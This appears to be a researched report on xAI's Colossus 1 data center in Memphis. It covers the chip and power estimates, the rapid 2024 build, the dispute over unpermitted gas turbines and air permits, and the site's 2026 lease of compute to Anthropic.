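# Colossus 1: the Memphis AI data center from xAI's construction to Anthropic's lease

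## What Colossus 1 is, who is involved, and how its size is measured

Colossus 1 is an AI data center in Memphis, Tennessee, in a 785,000-square-foot building that used to be an Electrolux appliance factory. Elon Musk's company xAI fitted it out in 2024 to train Grok, its family of AI models. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and agreed in May to lease all of the site's computing capacity to Anthropic, a rival AI developer. *Colossus 1*, a page in the research group Epoch AI's public directory of AI data centers, assumes that Anthropic was using the site by 1 June 2026.

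Computing power limits how large a model developers can train and how many users they can serve, and to get more of it they usually have to wait for someone to build a data center. In its May 2026 announcement, *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, Anthropic promised more than 300 megawatts of "new capacity" within the month. The capacity was new to Anthropic, but most of the chips had been running in Memphis for over a year.

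### The parties

Musk founded xAI in 2023. SpaceX acquired it in February 2026 and called it "an integral pillar" of its business in the *S-1/A*, the June 2026 amended prospectus for its public share offering. The unit's name has changed twice since the acquisition. Musk was calling it SpaceXAI by May 2026. On 4 October, after President Trump had called for the term "Super Intelligence" in place of AI, Musk said the unit would become SpaceXSI, according to Chu's *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk Says He Will Rename SpaceXAI To SpaceXSI* (2026), a Reuters story, gave no date for the change, but the company's website had the new name by mid-October, and its legal terms now name SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC. Nearly all the documents about Colossus 1 predate the second change and use xAI or SpaceXAI.

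Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, already had several suppliers of computing power before it added Colossus 1. It trains and runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia. It also competes with its new supplier, an oddity that Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk's interplanetary manifesto* noted in the prospectus.

Nvidia designs the processors in the building. Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), the city's utility, delivers the grid electricity, and the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation, generates it. Phoenix Investors, a Milwaukee firm that renovates old factories, was the landlord until May 2026.

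xAI built a second, larger data center in the Memphis area, Colossus 2. SpaceX's filings call the two sites "Colossus" and "Colossus II", but press reports often use "Colossus" for the whole Memphis cluster, so a figure for "Colossus" may cover one building or several.

### The chips and the work they do

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, performs many simple calculations at once. Engineers first developed GPUs to draw images, but large AI models also consist mostly of such calculations, and GPUs now do most of the arithmetic in building and running these models.

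Colossus 1 holds two generations of Nvidia GPU. The H100 and H200 belong to the Hopper generation and have the same peak arithmetic speed, but the H200 has more memory. The B200 belongs to the newer Blackwell generation. Nvidia also sells the B200 in a package called the GB200, which joins two B200s to a CPU. This packaging has caused much confusion in chip counts.

Training makes a model by processing enormous amounts of data and adjusting the model's internal numbers step by step. Inference runs the finished model to answer users. A single training run may need thousands of chips to exchange results as they work, whereas separate small groups of chips can answer separate users. A site with a mixture of chips can therefore suit inference better than training. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* gave the mixture as the reason why xAI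 could not use the site to train Grok and why Anthropic was using it for inference. However, xAI had in fact trained Grok models on the cluster.

### Five figures for one building

Published descriptions of Colossus 1 give at least five different sizes.

| Figure | What it measures | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Over 220,000 GPUs | Physical chips, stated as a minimum | Anthropic |
| 230,000 GPUs | 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 B200s | Musk's breakdown on X, which Epoch AI uses |
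| 276,000 H100-equivalents | The same chips, weighted by peak speed | Epoch AI |
| More than 300 megawatts | Probably power for the computers alone | Anthropic |
| 340 megawatts | Power for the computers alone | Epoch AI |

The counts of "over 220,000" and 230,000 chips most likely describe the same inventory, with the lower one rounded cautiously. Epoch AI treats them as roughly consistent. The difference doesn't come from leaving out newer chips. According to Converge Digest's *SpaceXAI Taps Colossus 1 for Anthropic*, the lower count includes H100, H200 and GB200 hardware, and the Hopper chips alone would come to only 200,000.

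An H100-equivalent is a unit for adding up different kinds of chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* defines it by peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which most large training runs now use, as far as the group knows. One H100 can do 1.979 × 10¹⁵ such operations per second. Nvidia's data sheets list twice that speed, but the chip can reach it only when it can skip certain zeros, so the group halves the listed figure. A site's size in H100-equivalents is the total peak speed of its chips divided by the speed of one H100.

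Each of Colossus 1's 200,000 Hopper chips counts as one, and each of its 30,000 B200s counts as about 2.53, so the B200s add roughly 76,000. The total is 276,000, or 5.46 × 10²⁰ operations per second for the whole building. The B200s, which are Blackwell chips, make up about 13% of the GPUs and provide more than a quarter of the computing power.

The unit only adds up the chips' theoretical speeds. It ignores how well they work together and how much memory they have, so an H200's extra memory over an H100 doesn't count. A mixed cluster of 276,000 H100-equivalents may therefore train a model more slowly than 276,000 actual H100s would.

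Counting GB200s could introduce a larger error because each one contains two B200 GPUs. Musk said the Blackwell part of the inventory was 30,000 GB200s. Taken literally, that means 60,000 B200s, for a total of 260,000 GPUs and about 352,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI has found that people in the industry who quote such numbers usually mean individual B200s, so it counts 30,000. Anthropic's announcement supports that reading, since a company with access to 260,000 GPUs would be unlikely to advertise 220,000.

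### Megawatts

The industry also measures data centers by the electricity they can draw, in megawatts (millions of watts). IT power is what the computers can draw, and total site power adds cooling, lighting and losses in the electrical equipment. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* puts the total 20 to 50% above IT power, which would be roughly 410 to 510 megawatts for Colossus 1. Average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of capacity, because machines stand idle or need maintenance.

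Anthropic did not specify which kind of power it meant by "more than 300 megawatts". Epoch AI presumes it meant IT power, which can be checked against the group's own estimates. These imply about 1.39 kilowatts for each Hopper GPU and 2.07 for each B200, including a share of the surrounding server and network equipment, so 200,000 Hopper chips and 20,000 B200s would need about 319 megawatts. If Anthropic had meant power for the whole site, a typical allowance for cooling would leave only about 215 to 250 megawatts for the computers, too little even for the Hopper chips. So "more than 300" is very probably a lower bound on the same quantity for which "340" is an estimate.

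Owners want newer chips because a B200 draws about one and a half times as much power as an H100 but does two and a half times as much arithmetic.

### Where the estimates come from

Few data center owners publish an inventory, so Epoch AI relies largely on outside evidence. Large AI data centers give off so much heat that most need rows of cooling machines on the roof or beside the building, and satellites can photograph these machines. Analysts identify the type of machine, count the units and measure the fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of several hundred cooling products, then estimates how much heat each unit can remove. To get IT power, analysts multiply that figure by the number of units and divide by an allowance for heat that does not come from the computers.

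This method can be very accurate, but misidentifying the equipment can cause large errors. At a Google building in Omaha, the analysts saw seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly what a permit document implied. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, an impossible figure for a building of that size, before they found the mistake.

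When the number and type of chips are public, Epoch AI prefers to estimate power from them. It multiplies the number of chips by the power each one needs in its server, then adds 14% for other computing equipment. It seems to have used this method for Colossus 1. Its estimates rise in proportion to the chip counts, from 139 megawatts for 100,000 Hopper GPUs to 278 for 200,000, and its sources include Musk's breakdown of the GPUs, a disclosure from the electricity provider, and a permit for gas turbines.

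Satellite images are still a useful check. In September 2025 they showed that workers had removed some of the old chillers and were adding cooling towers, and that a new substation did not yet appear to be connected. Epoch AI cut its estimate for that date from 340 to 268 megawatts, then returned it to 340 for November. No one had reported that chips had been removed from the building, so the estimate is better understood as how much computing the site could power and cool on a given day.

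The cooling model behind the 340-megawatt estimate could in theory be off by a factor of two in either direction. When Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, the model's predictions were between 77 and 118% of it, although the group had tuned the model partly on those same cases. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for a site of this size would be a range of about 240 to 480 megawatts. The size of Colossus 1 is probably known more precisely than that, because the chip count and Anthropic's two figures agree closely, but all three come from companies with an interest in the deal. Outsiders cannot count the GPUs, but they can confirm that the building is about the right size for 230,000 of them.

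They also cannot fully retrace the analysts' steps. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the published method does not explain in detail how to read the images.

### Four meanings of owning compute

"Compute" is the industry's word for computing power. A company described as having compute may own the chips, own the building, operate the machines or use them. At Colossus 1, a single company has rarely done all four.

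SpaceXAI owns the chips, which account for most of the site's cost. Epoch AI estimates the total at $12.9 billion, based on a general rule of $38 billion per gigawatt rather than xAI's accounts. The rule assigns about two thirds of the cost to servers and networking.

Phoenix Investors owned the building for almost two years of its use as a data center. It bought the empty factory in late 2023 and had leased it to xAI by the following March, according to *Former Electrolux facility to house one of the world's largest supercomputers* (Ritter and Kirk, 2025). xAI trained Grok there while renting the building. On 23 May 2026 Phoenix Investors (2026) announced that an affiliate had sold the building and its 217 acres to a SpaceX subsidiary for $185 million, between 1 and 2% of the estimated cost of the whole site. SpaceX bought the building in the same month that it turned over the machines inside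 to run another company's models.

SpaceX still operates those machines. The press usually calls the arrangement a lease, as Musk did, but SpaceX's prospectus calls the contracts "Cloud Services Agreements" for "access to compute capacity" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Under such a contract, the customer runs its software on computers that the owner keeps and maintains, which can leave the owner with a good deal of control. In a post quoted in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026), Musk reserved a right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Willison, a software developer, saw this as a new supply risk for Anthropic.

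Anthropic is the user, a role that reports easily confuse with that of the operator. Almost three weeks after the deal, CoStar News' *Musk's rocket firm buys Memphis data center for AI projects* (2026) still described the building as one that xAI "uses as a data center". That fairly described who ran the site, but would have misled anyone who wanted to know whose models the chips were serving.

A count of computing power by company therefore depends on whether it lists chips by owner or by user. The May agreement doesn't change a table of owners, but it moves up to 276,000 H100-equivalents from SpaceXAI to Anthropic in a table of users, such as the one in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Users are also much harder to identify than owners, since companies often keep their rental arrangements secret. In the satellite image of 15 June 2026, taken after Anthropic had presumably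 started using Colossus 1, Epoch AI found no major changes to the site since February apart from some solar panels next to the building.

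## March to September 2024: from a closed appliance factory to 100,000 GPUs

### Why xAI wanted its own data center

Before it had Colossus 1, xAI rented its computing power. In a July 2024 post quoted by Data Center Dynamics, Musk said the company had contracted for 24,000 H100s from Oracle, a cloud provider, and had trained Grok 2 on them. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk's just fired up Colossus*, gives a lower figure of about 15,000 chips for that training run, and Buntz (2025), in *How xAI turned a factory shell into an AI 'Colossus'*, gives 8,000. Musk wanted 100,000 chips for Grok 3.

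xAI might have rented those too. It was negotiating a $10 billion expansion of the Oracle arrangement, but the talks had ended by 9 July, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI, Oracle end talks on $10 billion server deal* (2024). BusinessWorld gave two reasons: Musk wanted the machine sooner than Oracle thought achievable, and Oracle was worried about the power supply at the location xAI preferred. Musk's own explanation was about control. A company whose fate depended on being fastest, he wrote, "must have our own hands on the steering wheel", a line quoted by McKay, in *Musk's xAI Calls off $10 Billion Oracle Server Deal*.

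When those talks ended, xAI had held its Memphis lease for more than three months and work on the site was well under way. The break with Oracle therefore probably decided who would build and run the cluster rather than whether xAI would have one.

According to NewsNation's *Elon Musk finally reveals 'why Memphis' for xAI supercomputer*, Musk said at the launch of Grok 3 in February 2025 that builders had quoted him 18 to 24 months for a new data center, and that waiting that long would have made losing "a certainty". xAI's web page *Our gigafactory of compute* gives only the 24-month figure. Musk said xAI could not put up a building quickly enough, so it looked for a vacant factory in good condition. Forbes reported that the company considered seven or eight other sites and that Musk settled on Memphis in about a week.

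### The factory

The Electrolux plant continued production until 30 June 2022, according to Electrolux (2022). Many accounts date its closure to 2020, which was the plan when the company announced the closure in January 2019, as Risher (2019) reported in *Electrolux will shutter Memphis plant in 2020*. The building was about nine years old when production ended, and it had been idle for less than two years when xAI leased it.

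In October 2022, Electrolux agreed to sell the plant for $82.5 million, but the buyer asked to postpone the closing, and Electrolux still owned the plant at the end of 2023. Phoenix Investors then bought it for $35 million, according to property data in CommercialSearch's *SpaceX Pays $185M for Memphis Data Center*.

When Phoenix Investors (2023) announced its purchase of the plant, it described the building as "ready for its next manufacturer", but much of what it advertised also suited a data center. The building had heavy electrical feeds, a cooling tower, air conditioning throughout, a sprinkler system, ceilings up to 40 feet high and 61 loading docks. It also had plenty of land for outdoor equipment and was across the road from a TVA power plant.

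### A secret until June

xAI and Memphis officials had been making plans since March, Ted Townsend, the head of the Greater Memphis Chamber, said when he announced the project on 5 June. Quartz reported that the city had considered tax breaks to attract the company. The mayor later said that xAI had chosen to go without incentives and would pay its property taxes in full.

Few people in the city knew about the project before the announcement. The mayor, the chamber and utility representatives did, and MLGW officials had signed nondisclosure agreements, according to Michigan Public's *How Memphis became a battleground over Elon Musk's xAI supercomputer* (2024), an NPR story. Yolanda Cooper-Sutton, the district's City Council member, found out from the evening news, and other council members heard that day or the night before. Even then, Townsend would not say where the supercomputer would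 be, citing "global security concerns".

It is unclear how many days, if any, the secrecy saved, but it kept residents from objecting until about six weeks after work on the site had begun. It also led some reporters to mistake the date of the announcement for the date of the decision. Hetzner, for instance, wrote that xAI had selected the site only in June.

### How xAI built it

Reusing the factory probably saved the most time, since xAI did not have to build foundations, walls or a roof. Musk credited the existing building for the 122-day schedule. Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) of the research firm SemiAnalysis later wrote that xAI had built the cluster "from scratch", which is true of the computers but not of the building.

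Dell and Supermicro supplied the computers in racks, cabinets that xAI could roll into place and connect. A Bloomberg analyst quoted in Fortune (2024) expected each company to provide about half. *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster* (Kennedy, 2024) is the best public description. It is an account of a tour that Supermicro sponsored and Musk's team approved, so it describes Supermicro's racks in detail but doesn't cover Dell's.

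A Supermicro rack holds eight servers with eight H100s each, 64 GPUs in all. Eight racks form a group of 512 GPUs with its own network equipment, and almost 200 groups make up the first 100,000 chips. xAI divided them among four halls of about 25,000 GPUs each. The repeated design let crews do the same job for each group, and xAI could start using one hall while they were still filling the next.

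Liquid carries heat away from the GPUs inside each rack. Fans cool the remaining parts, and the warm air passes through a heat exchanger, similar to a car radiator, in the rack's rear door. The air leaves the rack about as cool as it entered, so xAI did not need large air handlers in the halls.

Water then carries the heat outside to chillers, which cool it and send it back. xAI saved time by renting this equipment, and Buntz reports that it leased a quarter of the mobile cooling capacity in the United States. Crews could park the rented machines next to the building and connect them, so xAI could put off the permanent cooling towers, which Epoch AI later spotted in satellite images, until 2025.

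The network had to make 100,000 chips work as one computer. Grok's developers used synchronous training, in which all the chips finish a step and exchange results before any starts the next, so one late message can hold up the whole cluster. Each GPU has its own 400-gigabit connection, and the servers' ordinary processors use a separate network. xAI chose Nvidia's version of Ethernet, the standard technology of office networks and the internet, over the more specialized InfiniBand that many supercomputers use. On ordinary Ethernet, streams of data often collide on the same link. Nvidia (2024), which sold xAI the equipment, said its version kept data throughput at 95%, compared with 60% for the standard kind. Neither Nvidia nor Kennedy says how much construction time this choice saved. It may have saved none, and it mattered more for what the cluster could do once it was running.

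Getting enough power was the hardest part. The factory's power supply was large for a manufacturer but far too small for the data center. In late July the site could draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, according to a second Data Center Dynamics report, although Buntz puts the factory's original supply at 15 megawatts. At Epoch AI's estimate of 1.39 kilowatts per Hopper GPU, 8 megawatts would run fewer than 6,000 GPUs, with nothing left for cooling. MLGW expected the full site to need 150 megawatts.

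xAI filled the gap with gas turbines on trailers, which began to arrive in June, without air permits. By early September there were at least 18. MLGW had by then approved 50 megawatts from the grid, but the other 100 needed the consent of TVA, which did not give it until November. Compared with waiting for that approval, the turbines saved at least two months, and compared with the usual process they may have saved years. Data centers of this size typically wait years for a grid connection, Michigan Public notes, and Musk complained on Cheeky Pint, a podcast, that a utility needs a year just to study a request.

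Training also makes a cluster's power demand fluctuate, because the chips work and then pause to exchange results. Musk spoke of swings of 10 to 20 megawatts. Kennedy writes that xAI put Tesla's Megapack batteries between the power supply and the computers to absorb these swings, which made the installation more reliable.

### What the 122 days and the 19 days measure

Musk announced on 2 September 2024 that his team had brought the "100k H100 training cluster online" that weekend. "From start to finish, it was done in 122 days," he wrote. He did not say when the count began, but 122 days before that weekend falls between 1 and 3 May, and xAI's timeline also lists the groundbreaking in May.

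Epoch AI dates the start of construction to 24 April, when a new road was visible on the site. The announcement came 131 days later, nine days more than xAI's count of 122. xAI may have started its count when more serious work began. The 122-day figure is still about right for the time from the start of construction to the announcement.

The figure leaves out the preparation. xAI had leased the building by March, at least 155 days before the announcement. CoStar says that xAI moved in only in early June, which would leave about three months for everything that followed. These dates can all be right, since a tenant can sign a lease and prepare the grounds before moving in.

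The other famous number is 19 days, which Nvidia defines as the time from the arrival of the first rack to the start of training. Nvidia does not say how many chips took part in that first training, and there is no reason to think all of them did. The 19 days fall within the 122 and measure how quickly xAI could get some of the machines working once the building was ready for them.

Later accounts applied the 19 days to more of the project. In October 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said they covered everything from the approval of the concept to the first training run, as quoted in TweakTown's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang talks about Elon Musk building world's largest supercomputer*. Data Center Frontier's *The Colossus Supercomputer* reports that xAI set up all 100,000 GPUs in 19 days and compares this with a normal build of four years.

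Neither version fits the dates. More than a month passed between the road and the public announcement in June, and no computer was running yet. Musk said on 22 July that the cluster was live, so some racks must have been in place by then. But Epoch AI estimates that the cluster still lacked three quarters of its GPUs 20 days later, so installing all of them took longer than 19 days.

### How many chips could run at once

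Musk announced the opening twice, and both times outsiders doubted that the cluster was complete. In his July post he described a system of 100,000 GPUs on a single network, but SemiAnalysis estimated that xAI had about 32,000 at that point and would bring the rest online by the fourth quarter. Data Center Dynamics also thought training was unlikely to have begun, because engineers would first need time to debug the system. It doubted Musk's stated launch time of 4:20 a.m. as well, because he has long joked about that number.

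Epoch AI estimates that Colossus had 25,000 H100s on 11 August, all in one of its four halls, with 35 megawatts of IT power. SemiAnalysis's estimate for three weeks earlier is higher, so at least one of the two is inaccurate, but both put the cluster at roughly a quarter to a third of its advertised size.

Epoch AI lists all 100,000 chips and 139 megawatts for 2 September. This only weakly confirms Musk's claim, because that is the date of his post and the estimate may be based on it. Going from 25,000 to 100,000 chips in 22 days would have meant adding more than 50 racks a day. xAI could have had many of the racks installed and waiting for power, but then the date they came "online" depends on how the word is defined.

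Two people who knew about xAI's chip order and the site's power supply told The Information in September that they believed fewer than half of the chips were operating, mainly for lack of power or network equipment. A rough calculation makes the power shortage plausible. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental group, thought the turbines could supply 50,000 homes. Michigan Public reported that 150 megawatts serve 100,000 homes, and at that rate the turbines would have provided about 75 megawatts. With 50 megawatts from the grid, the site would have had about 125, less than the computers could draw at full load even without cooling. Converting homes to megawatts is imprecise, and chips do not always draw their maximum power, so the calculation doesn't show how many were idle, but it suggests that xAI would have struggled to run them all near full load at the same time.

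Later that month, xAI apparently got all 100,000 chips running at the same time. Semafor, citing people with knowledge of the matter, reported that it had done so that week, making Colossus the most powerful known computer ever built. Kennedy, who had seen the site under construction in August, returned to find all four halls running. No one could open a server for him because they were in use for training jobs.

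Getting 100,000 GPUs to work together is a different job from installing them. According to Buntz, xAI's engineers described mismatched firmware, tangled network cables and cosmic rays that flipped bits in memory. They unplugged cables to test whether the system would stay stable. Some delay between installing the last rack and starting the first full-scale run is normal, and a few weeks is short.

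The length of the project therefore depends on which start and finish you choose. The last column assumes a date of 25 September for the week Semafor described.

| Start of the count | Days to Musk's announcement, 2 September | Days to all chips running, about 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March, the latest likely date of the lease | 155 | 178 |
| 24 April, first visible work | 131 | 154 |
| 3 May, the start that 122 days implies | 122 | 145 |

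Even the longest of these periods, just under six months, is far shorter than usual. Musk's estimate of 18 to 24 months for a typical build comes from an interested party, and Huang's four years is hard to take seriously as a benchmark. A better benchmark is SemiAnalysis's finding, cited in Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*, that Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took about 15 months to build other large training clusters. xAI took about 40% as long, counting from the lease to the day everything worked. The ratio is approximate because those clusters were not identical to Colossus 1 in size or design.

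### What others could copy

Competitors wanted to know how xAI had done it. The Information reported that employees of a rival data center company flew over the building in a propeller plane and photographed it. They noted the gas turbines and looked for clues about the cooling.

They had good reason to be interested, since opening a large facility even a few years early can be worth tens of billions of dollars, according to Scientific American. Any company with enough money can also copy much of the method by ordering liquid-cooled racks from Dell or Supermicro and network equipment from Nvidia. It can look for a vacant factory too, but few are as new as the Electrolux plant, and even fewer are next to a power station.

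The use of rented equipment is harder to copy on a large scale. If one site used a quarter of the country's mobile cooling, the whole fleet could supply only four such sites at a time. A company that brings in turbines before it has permits also depends on regulators to tolerate them.

xAI also had advantages that most companies lack. Hopper chips were scarce in 2024, with Microsoft, Google and Amazon all competing for them, and xAI got a head start by taking some from Tesla's supply, Hetzner writes. It had raised $6 billion in May, slightly more than the $5.3 billion that Epoch AI estimates the first 100,000 GPUs and their facilities cost. Few start-ups could have put that much into one building, and an established company might have hesitated to do so before it had secured the electricity.

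xAI itself was able to repeat the feat. At Colossus 2 it again brought in its own power instead of waiting for the grid, and it reached 200 megawatts in six months, Bisnow reports. So the speed did not depend on one lucky find in Memphis, though it may have depended on an owner who was willing to pay for temporary equipment and sort out the permanent supply later.

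## June 2024 to April 2026: gas turbines, permits and air pollution

The site had a grid connection of about 8 megawatts, but MLGW expected the data center to need 150. To close such a gap, a utility needs a substation to convert high-voltage power to a voltage the building can use, and it must make sure the rest of the network can carry the load. MLGW's head, Doug McGowen, told the City Council in January 2025 that the limit was "a physics problem, not a political problem". The remark appears in *xAI Colossus Memphis*, an unsigned compilation that quotes at length from the permit and the legal filings.

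The gas turbines that xAI brought in work much like jet engines but turn a generator. They kept the project on schedule but led to a long dispute over whether xAI had needed permits for them and how much they polluted the air in southwest Memphis.

### How the power supply grew

MLGW finished its first upgrade, to 50 megawatts from an existing substation near the plant, by 1 August 2024, at a cost of about $760,000. TVA's board approved a supply of 150 megawatts on 7 November, but xAI still had to build a second substation. Epoch AI saw it "almost connected" in a satellite image of 6 March 2025, although some accounts date the connection to 7 November. Fortune (2025) put xAI's spending on a substation at $35 million. The compilation gives a projected cost of about $24 million, which xAI would recover through a monthly allowance.

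Demand was growing faster than the grid supply, so xAI kept adding turbines after TVA's decision. By February 2025 it had doubled the number of GPUs, and Epoch AI estimates that the computers alone could then draw 278 megawatts. Cooling and other loads would have raised the total to roughly 330 to 420 megawatts. The turbine counts below come from satellite images that the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) used in a legal appeal, as reproduced in the compilation.

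| Date | Grid supply | Turbines on site | IT power (latest Epoch AI estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2024 | 8 MW | 16 | None yet |
| 24 November 2024 | 50 MW, with 150 approved | 27 | 139 MW |
| 26 February 2025 | 50 MW, second substation nearly ready | 34 | 278 MW |
| 1 July 2025 | Probably 150 MW | 26 | 278 MW |
| 11 February 2026 | Third substation connected | Permit allows 15 | 340 MW |

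By May 2025 xAI had also installed 168 Tesla Megapacks. These batteries absorb swings in demand and can bridge short interruptions, but they need charging, so they did not reduce the total power that the grid and turbines had to supply.

The third substation was still unconnected in September 2025, but Epoch AI's image of 11 February 2026 shows cables running from it to the building. By then the data center had been operating for well over a year and had depended on its own turbines for most of that time.

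### The county's 364-day reading

The Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, generally requires a company to get a permit before it builds a large stationary source of pollution, such as a power plant. In Memphis, the Shelby County Health Department issues these permits. The strictest requirements apply to "major" sources, which for a plant like this one means those that could emit more than 250 tons of a pollutant a year. The owner of a major source must install the best available pollution controls and model how its emissions would affect the surrounding air.

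According to SELC's timeline of the campaign, *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, the group asked the county for the site's permits on 1 August 2024 and learned there were none. On 26 August it asked the health department to investigate. The department told NPR that it regulates gas-burning generators only if they stay in the same place for more than 364 days.

That limit comes from the rules for "nonroad engines", a category meant for movable equipment. The law regulates these engines mainly by requiring manufacturers to certify that each model meets emission standards, and users do not need a stationary-source permit. In July 2025 the department wrote that it considered all temporary turbines, whatever their size, to be nonroad engines.

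SELC's main objection was that the turbines did not meet the definition of a nonroad engine. Under the Clean Air Act, an engine cannot be a nonroad engine if it is already subject to the federal emission standards for new stationary equipment. Those standards cover turbines that burn more than 10 million British thermal units (BTU) of fuel an hour, and the smallest ones at Colossus 1 burned about 60 million. Under the standards, a turbine can be stationary even if it sits on a vehicle. SELC's lawyers noted that the department had quoted the definition but left out the part about these standards.

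The county had some grounds for its view. Its lawyer, David Ayliffe, later said that officials of the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had told the department in several discussions that temporary turbines did not need permits. The EPA's regional office had also long held that turbines in place for less than 364 days did not need an operating permit, but SELC's case was mostly about the permit a company must get before construction.

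xAI may have exceeded even the county's limit. The satellite images show 14 small Caterpillar turbines on 12 June 2024 and four of the same model on 1 July 2025, which was 384 days later. They cannot show whether these were the same machines, since xAI could have swapped them in the meantime.

### Thirty-five turbines and a permit for fifteen

In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit to run 15 turbines around the clock. On 9 April SELC had the site photographed from the air and counted 35. *Musk's xAI data centre allegedly running illegal gas turbines* (Capacity Media) put their combined capacity at 422 megawatts, about as much as the whole data center could have drawn at the time. xAI had no permit yet, only the application for 15, though Data Center Dynamics reported that it had more than twice as many turbines as its permit allowed.

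Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, replied that only 15 of the 35 turbines were running. SELC then commissioned a second flight with a thermal camera, and images taken on 24 April showed heat from more than 30 turbines. The images are good evidence against the mayor's claim for that day, but they don't show how much power each turbine was producing or how many ran on other days. Hundreds of people attended the county's permit hearing the next day, and according to SELC every speaker opposed the permit.

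On 17 June SELC sent xAI a notice of intent to sue on behalf of the NAACP, the civil rights organization. A private group must normally give 60 days' notice before bringing a Clean Air Act case. According to SELC's timeline, xAI removed all the unpermitted turbines after this letter. The threat may have sped up the removal, but the count had already fallen from 35 to 26 by 1 July, and the second substation would have reduced the need for the turbines anyway.

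The health department granted the permit on 2 July. It covers 15 turbines of about 16.5 megawatts each, or nearly 250 megawatts in total. They have selective catalytic reduction, which uses a catalyst to turn most of the nitrogen oxides in the exhaust into nitrogen and water. The permit lists their potential emissions as 87.14 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Per megawatt, that is roughly a tenth of what SELC estimated for the 35 earlier turbines. xAI said the controls would make the site ["the lowest emitting of its kind in the country"]. That claim applies only to the permitted turbines, not to the ones xAI had been running.

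In the summer and autumn of 2025, the grid could supply 150 megawatts, or 200 if the 150 that TVA approved did not include the first 50. Epoch AI estimates that the computers could draw at least 268 megawatts, so xAI must have needed turbines for part of its ordinary load whenever the site was busy. The Greater Memphis Chamber's description of the 15 turbines as "secondary emergency power backups", reported by WREG, therefore did not fit that period. The turbines could have become true backups once the third substation was connected.

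### The appeal

SELC appealed the permit on 16 July 2025 on behalf of the NAACP and Young, Gifted & Green, a Memphis environmental group. It disputed the nonroad theory and also argued that the county had issued the wrong kind of permit by treating the 15 turbines as a new, minor source. According to the appeal, at least 11 other turbines were still operating when the department signed the permit, and they alone could emit at least 560 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. If those turbines counted, the site was already a major source and xAI should have gone through the stricter review.

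The appeal also criticized the permit's terms. The permit limits nitrogen oxides over any 12-month period but sets no hourly limits. It also doesn't require continuous measurement at the exhaust, though the county's draft permit for comparable turbines at TVA's Allen power plant did. The health department maintained that xAI had met all applicable rules, according to Tri-State Defender, and the department's lawyer later called the monitoring requirements stringent.

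xAI called the appeal "baseless" and "politically driven" in a statement to WREG. It said it had shut down all the temporary turbines at the site and was running only those that the permit allowed.

On 15 December the Memphis and Shelby County Air Pollution Control Board, whose members the city and county mayors appoint, spent seven hours hearing the appeal against xAI's permit. xAI and the health department asked the board to dismiss the appeal as moot, meaning that a ruling would no longer make a practical difference. xAI's lawyer also argued that the law on temporary turbines was "clear as mud". The board voted 6 to 1 to dismiss the appeal. SELC's lawyers objected that the board had not considered "the law on the merits", Tri-State Defender reported. The permit stayed in force, but the board did not decide whether xAI had needed one for the earlier turbines. Some members were uneasy about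 the county's approach, and The Daily Memphian's *While board finds xAI's air emissions permit valid, they were skeptical* (2025) reported that a change of policy might follow.

Press reports have sometimes described these proceedings as lawsuits. WREG wrote in July 2025 that the coalition had filed suit, when it had only given notice. *Anthropic moves into Musk's Memphis data center* (Wittenberg, 2026) also mentions lawsuits over Colossus 1 and a congressional probe. SELC's timeline, which runs to May 2026, lists no court case about the site, and research for this report found no petition asking the Tennessee courts to review the board's decision. The turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, serve Colossus 2 and numbered 69 by July 2026, according to *SpaceXAI's Colossus data center is fueling a massive backlash* (Gaffney). *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*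 (Stan, 2026) reports that a judge has refused to dismiss a separate NAACP lawsuit over those turbines.

### The EPA's rule on temporary turbines

Less than a month after the board's vote, the EPA finished revising its emission standards for new gas turbines. The agency's fact sheet, *New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), describes a new category for small and medium turbines that stay in one place for up to 24 months. These turbines may emit no more than 25 parts per million of nitrogen oxides when they burn natural gas. Owners can rely largely on the manufacturer's certificate instead of testing the turbines every year.

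Under the rule, a turbine that stays longer than 24 months loses its temporary status for its entire stay, so its owner can be in violation from the first day. An owner cannot restart the 24-month period by replacing one temporary turbine with another.

The EPA had considered exempting temporary turbines but decided against it. An exemption could have reclassified portable turbines as nonroad engines, and because the agency has never written nonroad standards for turbines, they might have had no emission limits. The EPA said that it had historically regulated even portable turbines as stationary sources, and that the existing definition of a nonroad engine excluded them. SELC had made nearly the same argument in Memphis.

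NAACP (2026) quotes SELC's Amanda Garcia as saying that companies "are not — and have never been" allowed to run such turbines without a permit. But the rule mainly sets emission standards, does not mention any violation by xAI and, by its own terms, does not apply to anything that happened before it took effect. It also encourages local regulators to speed up permits for small temporary plants. Still, the EPA's account of its past practice makes the county's reading of the definition hard to defend. The county's best remaining argument is that EPA officials had told it something different at the time. The compilation lists no federal enforcement action against xAI.

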